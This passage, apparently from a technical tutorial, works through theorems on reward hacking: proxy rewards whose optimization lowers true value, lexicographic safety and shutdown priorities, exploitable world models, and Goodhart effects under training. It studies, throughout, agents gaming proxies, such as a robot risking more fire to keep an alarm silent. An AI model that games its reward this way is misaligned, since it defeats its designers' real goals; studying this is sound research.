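Averaging depends on the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third can't change which of the two is preferred. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple.

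*From Axioms to Algorithms* notes that independence is often the most controversial of the axioms, and cites the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence forbids this combination of preferences.

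The theorem's conclusion can fail for a proxy that violates independence. Suppose a proxy scores a policy 1 if its average true value is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. A policy that passes always has a higher average true value than one that fails, so there are no reversals, even if the agent can follow every mixture. The proxy is also neither trivial nor equivalent to the true goal. It violates independence because outcomes worth 4 and 0 tie, but their mixtures with another outcome may not. Mixing each evenly with an outcome worth 10 gives averages of 7 and 5, and only the first passes.

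*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no reward function can rank policies in this way when some policies pass and others fail. More generally, it shows that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards.

The pass mark also has to apply to the policy's average. If the designer grades each run separately and averages the grades, the proxy is an ordinary expected value again. A policy that always earns 7 then passes every time. One that earns 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise has a higher true value, 8, but passes only 80% of the time. An agent that switches from the second policy to the first raises its pass rate but lowers its true value.

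### Goals that penalize risk

Designers may dislike risk, and whether that affects the theorem depends on how their goal represents it. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. A goal that averages the square root of the reward captures this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. This goal is still an average, so it satisfies independence and the mixing argument applies in full. A proxy that averages the plain reward has a reversal with this goal on these two options, since it ranks the gamble higher.

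Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, a designer cannot remove the reversal by adjusting the reward at each step so that the total behaves like a square root. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and a new reward function ranks every possible course of events as the old one does, its totals can differ from the old ones only by a scale factor and an added constant. A particular environment may still allow the adjustment. If the environment branches like a tree, for instance, each state has only one possible history, so the designer can tailor the reward to that history. But this requires knowing the environment in detail, and the adjusted rewards may encourage different behaviour in other environments.

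Penalizing variance, by contrast, breaks independence. Suppose a policy's score is its mean reward minus three times the variance. A certain reward of 1 scores 1, and a certain reward of 0 scores 0. Mixing each with the same half chance of 0 reverses their order. The first becomes an even gamble between 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. The second is still a certain 0, so it scores 0.

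A variance penalty can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If it always takes 1, its mean is 1.5 and its score under this penalty is 0.75. If it always takes the opposite of what it first received, its total and its score are always 1. They attribute the difficulty to their fifth axiom, about how earlier steps affect later preferences, and solve it by letting the reward depend on more information. That supplies the memory, but the penalty still violates independence.

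Under such a goal, the score of a mixture is not the average of its parts' scores, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that reversals exist, though they still may. For example, if the proxy is the mean, an even gamble between 0 and 1 scores higher than a guaranteed 0.4, but the variance-penalized goal ranks the guaranteed 0.4 far higher.

### Utility with strict priorities

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed what form utility theory takes without continuity. If preferences satisfy the other axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities in order of priority. The utility of a gamble is still an average, taken separately at each place in the list. The gamble with the higher utility in the first place is preferred. The second place matters only if the first is exactly tied, and so on down the list. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries arrange words this way.

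*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the result more simply and explains the hierarchy by sorting the gaps between preferences into levels. Two gaps belong to different levels when no number of copies of the smaller one adds up to the larger.

As with ordinary utilities, changing the scale or origin at any level makes no difference. Adding any multiple of a higher-priority utility to a lower-priority one also makes no difference, because the lower one matters only between options that tie on the higher one, and those options all gain the same amount.

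In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend Hausner's theorem to agents that act over time. They also give a simple condition, called Safety First, under which the list has exactly two entries. Under this condition, there is one unsafe outcome, and a gamble with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble with no chance of it. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* has a similar theorem, in which continuity holds within one set of outcomes but not for those outside it.

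Suppose the cleaning robot could set the house on fire and its owner's preferences satisfy Safety First. A gamble that cleans the whole house with probability p and burns it down otherwise is then worse than doing nothing for every p below 1, and better at p = 1. There is no break-even probability at which the gamble and doing nothing are equally good, so the continuity axiom fails.

In the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, a safe outcome has the utility list (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The average of the first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so the policy with the lower probability is always preferred. Ordinary utility matters only when the probabilities are exactly equal.

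For an agent that acts over time, they assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two utilities of everything that follows an event. If the event is safe, earns a reward r and doesn't end the run, the utility list from that event onwards is

( u₁ , (1 + u₁)·r + γ·u₂ ).

The factor 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, so a reward earned before a disaster counts for nothing. Like ordinary processes, these provably always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, provided that the multipliers on later utility are below 1. Constrained problems, where an agent maximizes one reward subject to limits on others, violate both continuity and independence and can lack such a policy.

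### Strict priorities and reversals

Suppose the robot owner's true goal is to avoid fires first and clean rooms second. A proxy that scores only the probability of avoiding a fire has no reversals with this goal, even if the robot can follow every mixture. A policy that scores higher on the proxy has a lower fire risk, so it is also better under the true goal. The proxy is not trivial, and it is not equivalent to the true goal because it ignores cleaning. Continuity rules out such proxies in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Their proof fails here because some policies have no break-even probability under the true goal.

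This proxy gives the robot no reason to clean anything. Suppose the designer adds a second priority that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen, although the owner cares equally about all three. The robot still never accepts a higher fire risk in exchange for cleaner rooms, but reversals can now occur among policies with the same fire risk. Mixing such policies doesn't change the risk, so the theorem for ordinary values applies within each group of equally safe policies. For example, if none of the options risks a fire, tossing a coin to choose between cleaning the attic and doing nothing again scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen, but serves the owner worse.

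A lexicographic proxy without reversals must therefore match the true goal's priorities in order from the top. Each level of the proxy must agree with the true goal, up to the permitted changes, on policies that tie at all higher levels. The designer can simplify the proxy by dropping the lowest priorities, but can't skip a priority in the middle or approximate any level.

If the first priorities themselves disagree, the reversals affect safety. Suppose the proxy's first priority is to avoid fires that the smoke alarm registers, while the owner wants to avoid all fires. For simplicity, score each outcome on the first priority alone:

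| Outcome | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| no fire | 0 | 0 |
| fire without an alarm | 0 | −1 |
| fire with an alarm | −1 | −1 |

No two of these outcomes form a reversal, because the objectives disagree only about ties, but mixtures of them can. A 20% chance of a fire without an alarm scores 0 on the proxy and −0.2 on the true goal, while a 10% chance of a fire with an alarm scores −0.1 on both. The robot would choose the first, doubling the risk of fire to keep the alarm silent. In general, if neither first priority is trivial and the two are not equivalent, an agent that can follow every mixture has a reversal at that level, and lower priorities on either list cannot undo it.

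The proxy may also be an ordinary reward function while only the true goal has strict priorities. Suppose the proxy gives the robot 3 for cleaning the whole house and −1,000 for a fire. Cleaning the house with a fire risk of ε is worth 3(1 − ε) − 1,000ε, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing when ε is below about 0.3%. The owner would rather the robot do nothing than take any risk of fire. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the risk the proxy accepts to about 0.0003%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. If the proxy has no penalty for fires at all, it favors cleaning even at a 99% risk, because a 1% chance of earning 3 is better than the 0 for doing nothing.

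Skalse and Abate prove the general result that no reward function reproduces a ranking based on strict priorities if at least two of the rewards in the list are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor exact opposites. A large penalty can still make the right policy optimal in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a high enough penalty outweighs anything that the riskier ones can gain. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known. But a reward with the right optimal policy can still misrank the policies that training passes through on the way.

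### Whether real goals have strict priorities

Strict priorities are easiest to justify for shutdown commands. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an agent that earns a fixed bonus for obeying such a command and ordinary utility for its tasks. The bonus must exceed anything the agent could gain from a task by disobeying. If the agent could complete several tasks, the bonus must exceed their combined gain, so no fixed bonus is enough when the number of tasks has no limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus a small task utility equals infinity plus a large one, and the agent could no longer tell good work from bad. Giving obedience strict priority over task utility solves both problems.

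*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses five separate objectives, which put deference to people and access to the off switch ahead of truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Strict gaps between their weights enforce the order. The task reward is bounded, so a finite weight can exceed the total reward the task could ever give, even if the supply of tasks is endless. But with finite weights, the agent would still accept a small enough probability of disobedience in exchange for more task reward.

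Some agents apply strict priorities directly. One in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first selects the actions that minimize expected violations of its norms. It breaks ties with a further measure of compliance, and uses its ordinary reward only to choose among actions that are still tied.

The main objection to strict priorities is that some risks are unavoidable. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive out for coffee. People don't give even their own lives strict priority, since they cross roads for minor conveniences. Very unequal but finite weights describe such choices better, and they satisfy continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues say that goals that rule out any trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

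Even someone with strict priorities may rarely need the lower ones. If nearly every action slightly changes the risk of disaster, options almost never tie exactly on the top priority, so it determines nearly every choice. A forum post, *VNM expected utility theory*, therefore proposes reading ordinary utility as a description of strong preferences only. Being indifferent between two options would then mean not caring enough about the difference to sacrifice any chance of something important.

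Some standard results also no longer hold without continuity. If utilities are ordinary numbers, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium in randomized strategies, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fishburn shows in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* that such an equilibrium may not exist when utilities have strict priorities.

A common compromise is to let the agent accept a small loss on a higher priority. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes methods that set thresholds for the higher objectives or tolerate a specified loss in them. This keeps small errors in estimated risk from determining every choice, and it lets a robot drive even though driving carries some risk. But within the permitted loss, the agent can again give up safety for an arbitrarily small gain in its task.

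Benavoli and colleagues think that shutdown avoids most of these difficulties, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when an autopilot switches off. Chance still matters, though, because an agent that gives strict priority to the probability of a successful shutdown will refuse any task that makes the off switch even slightly more likely to fail, however useful the task is.

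## Does the result hold for agents that randomize only step by step, or only a little?

A memoryless agent can't remember which policy it drew, so Skalse and colleagues say the mixing argument doesn't apply to memoryless policies. They prove the result for these policies another way.

Their hallway shows the difficulty. Suppose it has five positions, the agent starts in the middle, and walking into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Let γ be one half, and suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at either end. An agent that always goes left arrives at step 2, so its value is 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. Always going right is worth the same, and so is picking one of the two directions at random at the start and keeping to it. But an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step often turns back, and its value is only 4/19, or about 0.21.

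In this hallway, though, the agent doesn't need a memory. It can toss a coin in the middle to choose a direction and walk away from the middle everywhere else, because its position shows which direction it chose. In most environments the state reveals less about the past. Even so, there is always a memoryless policy with the same visit counts as the mixture, and therefore the same value under every reward function.

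### Matching a mixture's visit counts

Take any policy, including a mixture, and let F(s,a) be its visit counts. Let N(s) be the visit count of state s, which is the sum of F(s,a) over all actions. Now define a memoryless policy σ that takes action a in state s with probability

σ(a|s) = F(s,a) / N(s).

In states that the original policy never visits, σ can do anything. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, uses this formula to show that σ has the same visit counts as the original policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, credit the result for discounted problems to Borkar. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, say that textbooks have reported it for decades.

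The proof counts arrivals. An agent is in state s′ either because it started there or because it has just come from some other state and action. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving there after taking a in s, then

N(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ F(s,a) P(s′|s,a).

This holds for every policy, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. F(s,a) equals N(s)σ(a|s) by the definition of σ, and substituting this gives the equations that the state counts of σ must satisfy. When γ is below 1, these equations have only one solution, so σ visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the original policy does.

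In the two-state example, consider an even mixture of "always stay" and "always go to state 1". The first policy stays in state 0 with a count of 1, and the second leaves it with a count of 0.5. The mixture halves each count, so σ leaves state 0 with probability 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1/3. This is below 1/2 because an agent that always stays spends longer in state 0 and so accounts for more of the visits to it. Under the original rewards, σ has a value of 2, halfway between the two policies' values of 1 and 3, whereas leaving with probability 1/2 had a value of about 2.33.

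The two agents still behave differently. If an agent following the mixture stays in state 0 once, it stays there forever, while an agent following σ eventually leaves. After one step, the σ agent is in state 0 with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the mixture, but from the second step on it is less likely to be there than the mixture agent. These differences cancel in the discounted total, so they don't matter for a goal that averages total reward, though they would for one that penalizes variance.

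The matching policy also depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the mixture is half "always stay" and half "always switch". If both starting states are equally likely, the matching policy switches with probability 1/2 in either state. If the agent always starts in state 0, the matching policy leaves state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 1 with probability 1. This dependence is not a problem here because the theory keeps the starting distribution fixed.

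So for any two memoryless policies, every point on the line segment between their value pairs is the value pair of some memoryless policy. The value pairs of memoryless policies therefore form a convex set, and the convexity proof applies to these policies unchanged.

### Agents with a smaller choice of policies

An agent with fewer options may not be able to use the matching policy. Suppose an agent must choose one main action in each state and take it at least 99% of the time. It can nearly always stay or nearly always switch, but matching an even mixture of these would require it to take each action half the time. So the value pairs of such an agent need not form a convex set.

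The theorem does not hold for some restricted agents, even those with infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues describe three policies A, B and C, where the true goal ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks A first and ties the other two. Suppose the true values are 10, 5 and 0, and the proxy values are 10, 5 and 5. If the agent can follow A or any mixture of B and C, there are no reversals, because all the mixtures tie on the proxy and A is best under both objectives. Yet the proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true goal. If the agent can instead mix A with B, or A with C, reversals appear. For example, an even mixture of A and C scores higher on the proxy than a mixture of 20% A and 80% B (7.5 against 6), but lower on the true goal (5 against 6).

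Skalse and colleagues found that it is enough for the agent to have a little freedom in every direction, meaning that its set of policies contains an open set. A set of memoryless policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. In the two-state example, a memoryless policy is a point in a square, and the point's coordinates are the probabilities of leaving state 0 and state 1. A set of policies contains an open set if it contains even a tiny disc in this square. With more states and actions, the square becomes a shape with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, because in each state all but one of the action probabilities can vary freely.

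Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. If a proxy and a true goal have no reversals on that set, and neither is trivial there, they are equivalent on it.

### The proof from visit counts

A policy's value is nonlinear in its action probabilities but linear in its visit counts, so the proof works with visit counts. Every policy in an open set gives each action a positive probability, because a probability of zero could not go any lower. Such a policy reaches every state, so dividing F(s,a) by N(s) recovers its action probabilities from its visit counts. Different policies in the set therefore have different visit counts, and the counts change continuously with the policy. There are |S| × |A| counts, but the arrival equations, one for each state, leave only |S|(|A| − 1) free to vary, the same as the number of free action probabilities. By invariance of domain,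 a theorem in topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. So if the visit counts of a policy in the set change by a small enough amount and still satisfy the arrival equations, the new counts belong to another policy in the set.

In the two-state example, let u be the visit count for leaving state 0 and v the count for leaving state 1. These two numbers determine the other counts. Take the earlier proxy and the true goal that differs from it only by paying 1.4 instead of 1 for remaining in state 1. In terms of u and v, their values are

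J_proxy = 1 + 4u and J_true = 1.4 + 4.4u − 0.8v.

The policies with the same proxy value as a given policy lie on a vertical line, where u is constant. Those with the same true value lie on a line with slope 5.5. The two lines cross at the given policy, and between them is a wedge where u is higher and v has risen by more than 5.5 times as much. Every policy in that wedge has a higher proxy value and a lower true value than the given policy. Any disc around the given policy, however small, contains part of the wedge.

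The general proof replaces these lines with hyperplanes, the flat surfaces on which one objective is constant. If the two objectives' hyperplanes through a point in the open set differ, the wedge between them gives a reversal near that point. So two objectives with no reversals must have the same hyperplanes.

This extends from the small open set to every policy the agent has. If two policies, π and π′, tie on the proxy, they also tie on the true goal. To show this, we start from the visit counts of a third policy, one in the open set, and move a tiny fraction of the way towards those of π, and separately the same fraction of the way towards those of π′. If the fraction is small enough, both end points belong to policies in the open set. The difference between the end points is a scaled-down copy of the difference between π and π′, so the end points also tie on the proxy. They therefore lie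 on the same hyperplane and tie on the true goal, which means π and π′ do too. The same reasoning works with the objectives swapped, so the proxy and the true goal have exactly the same ties. Since there are also no reversals, they rank all the policies in the same order.

This last step also strengthens the theorem. If two objectives are equivalent on an open set, they are equivalent on all memoryless policies. If two objectives have a reversal anywhere among the memoryless policies, they have one inside every open set.

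A designer has few proxies to choose from if the proxy must rank all memoryless policies as the true reward does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the only three kinds of change to a reward function that preserve this ranking. The designer can multiply all rewards by the same positive number. If rewards depend on the next state, the designer can redistribute them among the possible next states, as long as the average reward for each action stays the same. The designer can also assign a number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, which is called potential shaping. The trivial rewards in the two-state example, under which every policy is worth −0.5, are a case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1.

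### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues show that reversals still occur when we exclude policies that score badly on the proxy, which a good learning algorithm would avoid, or when we exclude very random policies.

The first restriction allows only policies whose proxy value is within some margin ε of the best. Adding a tiny amount of noise to an optimal policy changes its value only slightly, and the noisy policy stays within the margin under any further small change. The second restriction allows only policies that take one action with probability at least δ in each state, for some δ below 1. Here one can add random actions with a total probability below 1 − δ to any deterministic policy. (The published proof mistakenly requires noise above δ, but this doesn't affect the result.) Both sets of policies contain an open set, so Theorem 1 applies to both.

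The two-state example has a reversal that satisfies both restrictions at once:

| Chance of leaving state 0 | Chance of leaving state 1 | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 4.9866 | 4.9906 |
| 99.6% | 100% | 4.9893 | 4.9893 |

Both policies switch states at least 99% of the time, and both have proxy values within 0.014 of the maximum, 5. Changing from the first to the second raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, although no change between two of the four deterministic policies does both. The agent gives up an occasional stay in state 1, which the proxy undervalues, and sometimes stays in state 0 instead.

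A little exploration noise is therefore enough for reversals, provided the agent can vary it. An agent that takes a random action at a fixed rate has only one policy for each deterministic policy. Its set of policies is therefore finite, so it contains no open set and the theorem doesn't apply.

Fixed noise can still do harm by breaking ties. In the same example, "always stay" and "always go to state 0" both have proxy value 1, while their true values are 1.4 and 1. If the agent takes the wrong action 1% of the time, the proxy values become 1.04 and 1.06 and the true values about 1.44 and 1.06, so the worse policy has the higher proxy value. This happens because an agent heading for state 0 spends more time there and so leaves it by accident more often, and the proxy reward for each departure is 3.

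Language models keep some randomness even when training removes most of it. Engineers measure this randomness as entropy, which is zero if the model always picks the same next word or word fragment in a given context. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The agent largely stopped exploring but was still not deterministic. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training, because a model that no longer explores learns less. Making a model fully deterministic during training would go against that advice.

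But randomizing isn't enough to satisfy the condition of Theorem 1, which requires that the agent be able to adjust its action probabilities in every state independently. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so changing a parameter to alter its behaviour in one context usually alters it in others. The policies it can represent need not contain an open set, so Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee a reversal for such a system.

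### A proof from small changes

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a more general theorem using gradients. The gradient of a value at a given policy lists how quickly the value changes as each free action probability changes, and it points in the direction that raises the value fastest. A small change to the policy raises the value if its angle with the gradient is less than 90 degrees and lowers it if the angle is greater.

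Suppose a small change to a policy raises its value under one objective and lowers it under the other. A short step in the direction of that change and a short step in the opposite direction give two policies that the objectives rank in opposite orders, so the two form a reversal. Such a change exists whenever the gradients of the two values point in different directions. If the gradients are exactly opposite, we can follow either one. Otherwise, we can choose a direction that makes an acute angle with one gradient and an obtuse angle with the other.

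The only other possibility is that the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open set, wherever neither is zero. The paper proves that the objectives are then equivalent. Value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and if functions of this kind satisfy an equation throughout an open set, they satisfy it everywhere they are defined. The gradients are therefore parallel at every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. The paper also shows that neither gradient is zero at any such policy, so they can't switch from pointing the same way to pointing opposite ways.

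Any two of these policies with the same value under the first objective can be connected by a continuous path that keeps that value constant, because the visit counts of all policies with that value form a convex set. Each small step along the path is perpendicular to the first gradient, and therefore also to the second, so the second value doesn't change either. The two objectives therefore have the same ties, and since their gradients point the same way, a higher value under one means a higher value under the other. Continuity extends this to policies that give some actions zero probability.

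The first half of this proof also works for a neural network, with its parameters in place of the action probabilities. If a small change to the parameters raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, the network has a reversal, whether or not its policies contain an open set. If no such change exists, the proof's conclusion no longer follows, because gradients that agree on every policy the network can represent don't guarantee that the two objectives are equivalent on all memoryless policies.

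### Wrong models of the world

The gradient proof also works when the reward function stays fixed and one value comes from the real environment and the other from the agent's model of it. This matters for agents that plan or train inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that such models can look convincing while violating the dynamics they should imitate, and that their errors compound over long simulations.

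*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some policy is strictly better than another according to the model but strictly worse in reality. The paper proves that a model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the model or the real environment is trivial on those policies or the two rank them all in the same order. As with wrong rewards, restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

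Theorem 1 couldn't establish this because its proof compares two sets of rewards on the same visit counts. When the model is wrong, each policy has one set of visit counts in reality and another in the model, so there is no common space in which both values are linear.

For the same reason, it matters more with a wrong model whether an agent randomizes once or at every step. Suppose an agent stands in front of a door and can push or wait at each step. Once through, it earns 1 at every step for ever, and γ is one half. In reality a push always opens the door, but in the agent's model it works only half the time. If the agent pushes with probability x at each step, its real value is 2x/(1 + x) and its value in the model is 2x/(2 + x). Both rise with x, so the model ranks all memoryless policies correctly. It makes a mistake only when the agent can also follow mixtures:

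| Policy | Value in the model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| push with probability 0.36 at each step | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| decide once, by a fair coin, to push always or never | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The mixture looks better in the model but is worse in reality. With a wrong reward function, adding mixtures to the full set of memoryless policies can't create the first reversal, because some memoryless policy already achieves each mixture's value pair. Here, a memoryless policy must push with probability 1/3 to match the mixture's visit counts in reality but with probability 0.4 to match them in the model, so no memoryless policy can match both.

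Exploitation is closely related to reward hacking, because whenever a wrong model makes an agent misjudge which of two policies is better, a wrong reward could cause the same mistake. Suppose that π is better than π′ in reality but worse in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a reward function under which the same two policies form a reversal in the real environment. This function gives each action in each state a reward equal to the visit count of π′ minus that of π. The value of π′ then exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is positive.

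The converse is false. The cleaning robot makes a single decision and earns its reward at once, so it has no later states to mispredict, but it can still hack its proxy. The paper also gives an example with decisions at every step. It has two states, equally likely at the start, and a different action earns 1 in each. One policy always takes the rewarded action, a second takes the same action everywhere and so earns the reward in only one state, and a third never takes the rewarded action. The policies rank in that order whatever the transition probabilities are, so no error in the model can reverse any of them. But a proxy that rewards the wrong action in each state reverses the whole ranking.

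## Will an optimizer actually make the trade, and how much can it cost?

The theorems prove that a reversal exists among an agent's policies, but not that training will find it or that the loss would be large. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy and a true goal are hackable isn't enough to determine whether the resulting policy does well, badly or catastrophically.

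Randomization may not matter at all. An agent that fully maximizes a single proxy gains nothing by randomizing, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### Full optimization needs no randomness

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the visit counts of any memoryless policy are a weighted average of the visit counts of deterministic policies. Value is linear in visit counts, so the policy's value is the same weighted average of the deterministic policies' values. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one deterministic policy is worth at least as much as the randomized one.

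Both objectives rank the earlier behaviours A, B and C in that order, so an agent that fully optimizes either one always follows A, even though mixtures of the three contain infinitely many reversals.

The same is true whenever the objectives have no reversals among the deterministic policies and one deterministic policy π has a higher proxy value than all the others. Suppose some other deterministic policy π′ had a higher true value than π. Since π has the higher proxy value, the two would form a reversal, contradicting the assumption that there are none. So no deterministic policy has a higher true value than π. Some deterministic policy is optimal for the true goal, so no randomized policy has a higher true value either. Under these conditions, forbidding a fully optimized agent to randomize would gain the designer nothing.

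The second condition can fail when there are ties. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), the cleaning robot can skip the kitchen and still get the highest score, but the owner then loses a third of the possible true value. A small extra term in the proxy can settle the tie the wrong way. If the robot also loses 0.01 for the electricity it uses in each room it cleans, skipping the kitchen scores 1.98 and cleaning it scores 1.97, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy always leaves the kitchen dirty.

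The damage from a tie is limited, though, as long as the deterministic policies have no reversals. Every policy with a lower proxy value then has a true value no higher than that of the worst tied policy. In the robot's case, the worst tied policy is worth 2, and no policy that the proxy ranks lower is worth more.

### When optimization ends in a mixture

Randomization matters when something keeps the agent from settling on its favourite deterministic policy. One such obstacle is a budget. Suppose that A, B and C have these average costs, and that the agent's average cost may not exceed 5:

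| Behaviour | Average cost | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following A every time would exceed the cost limit, but the agent can follow A with probability 5/9 and C otherwise. This costs exactly 5 on average and is worth 50/9, or about 5.56, under both objectives. No policy within the limit scores higher on the proxy, because A earns 10/9 of proxy value per unit of cost and B earns only 1. A deterministic agent can stay within the limit only by following B or C, so it chooses B and earns 6 of true value. Randomizing therefore raises the proxy value by 0.56 and lowers the true value by 0.44.

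The gamble does harm here because 5/9 lies between B's break-even probabilities, which are 0.5 under the proxy and 0.6 under the true goal. If B's true value were 5.3, the gamble would be better than B under both objectives. In constrained problems generally, a ban on randomizing can lower true value as easily as raise it. The harm also depends on the budget being a limit on the average. If every run had to stay within 5, the agent could never follow A.

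Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent is learning to do A instead of B, and partway through training it does A 55% of the time and C otherwise. A designer who keeps whichever version scores higher on the proxy will keep this one and lose 0.5 of true value. With more training, the probability of A would pass 60% and the loss would disappear.

Developers often penalize a language model for moving away from a base policy, such as the model before the current stage of training. The usual penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. Under this penalty, the best policy for a one-time choice gives each option a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(proxy value/λ), so it mixes all the options that the base policy uses.

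Suppose the base policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 6%, 56% and 38%, and λ is 5. The optimal policy under the penalty chooses them with probabilities of about 19%, 65% and 16%, which gives a proxy value of 5.1 and a true value of 5.8. A deterministic agent facing the same penalty would choose B, which has a proxy value of 5 and a true value of 6, so randomizing again gains proxy value and loses true value.

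Both agents still do much better than the base policy, whose true value is about 4. In a one-time choice whose options have no reversals, this penalty can never leave the agent with a lower average true value than the base policy, because every option that gains probability has a higher proxy value than every option that loses it and, without reversals, at least as high a true value. This guarantee no longer holds if even one bad answer has a higher proxy value than a better one.

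### The path that training takes

An agent's route to the optimum determines whether it meets a reversal. Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent, which always changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path.

Suppose the agent starts with an even mixture of A, B and C. Steepest ascent first moves probability from C to A, leaving B at one third. It then moves probability from B to A once C has none left. The true value rises from 5.33 to 8.67 and then to 10, without falling. Reversals exist close to every point on the first part of this route, but training does not reach them.

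In other problems, the route does lead to a loss. Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law geometrically, treating each reward function as a direction in the space of visit counts. If the proxy's direction and the true goal's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts inside the set of possible visit counts, both values rise at first. Eventually the path reaches the boundary of the set, where some action's probability has fallen to zero. It then has to turn and follow the boundary, which may lower the true value. The path can turn several times, and each turn reduces the proxy value gained per unit of distance and raises the risk of losing true value.

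To measure how often such losses occur, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random transition functions. They blended each true reward with a second random reward to produce a series of proxies, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true value first rose and then fell.

The size of the fall is defined as how much worse the fully optimized policy does on the true goal than the best policy along the way. A fall therefore means that the proxy's optimum is not the best policy for the true goal, which requires a tie or a reversal among the deterministic policies. Banning randomization would not have prevented this, since a deterministic agent can reach the same optimum.

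Karwowski and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the proxy and true reward directions are at most an angle θ apart. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The rule stops training once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ falls below sin θ, because each further step would then make at least one possible true goal worse.

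In the experiments, this prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. It can also stop training before the agent reaches a deterministic policy, so the safer policy may be randomized.

Training can go wrong even when the proxy's optimum is the right one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, a common method that adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher average reward. Suppose a poor output starts out more likely than the best one and has a proxy score between the agent's current average and the best output's score. The agent may then linger near the poor output, which slows the rise in true reward.

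### How large the loss can be

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes three measures of harm: the largest gap between proxy and true value across a set of policies, the gap an agent reaches while optimizing the proxy, and the largest fall in true value during training. The policy with the highest proxy value is usually not the one with the largest gap, because true value also varies between policies. An upper limit on the gap for the whole set therefore often overstates the gap that training will reach.

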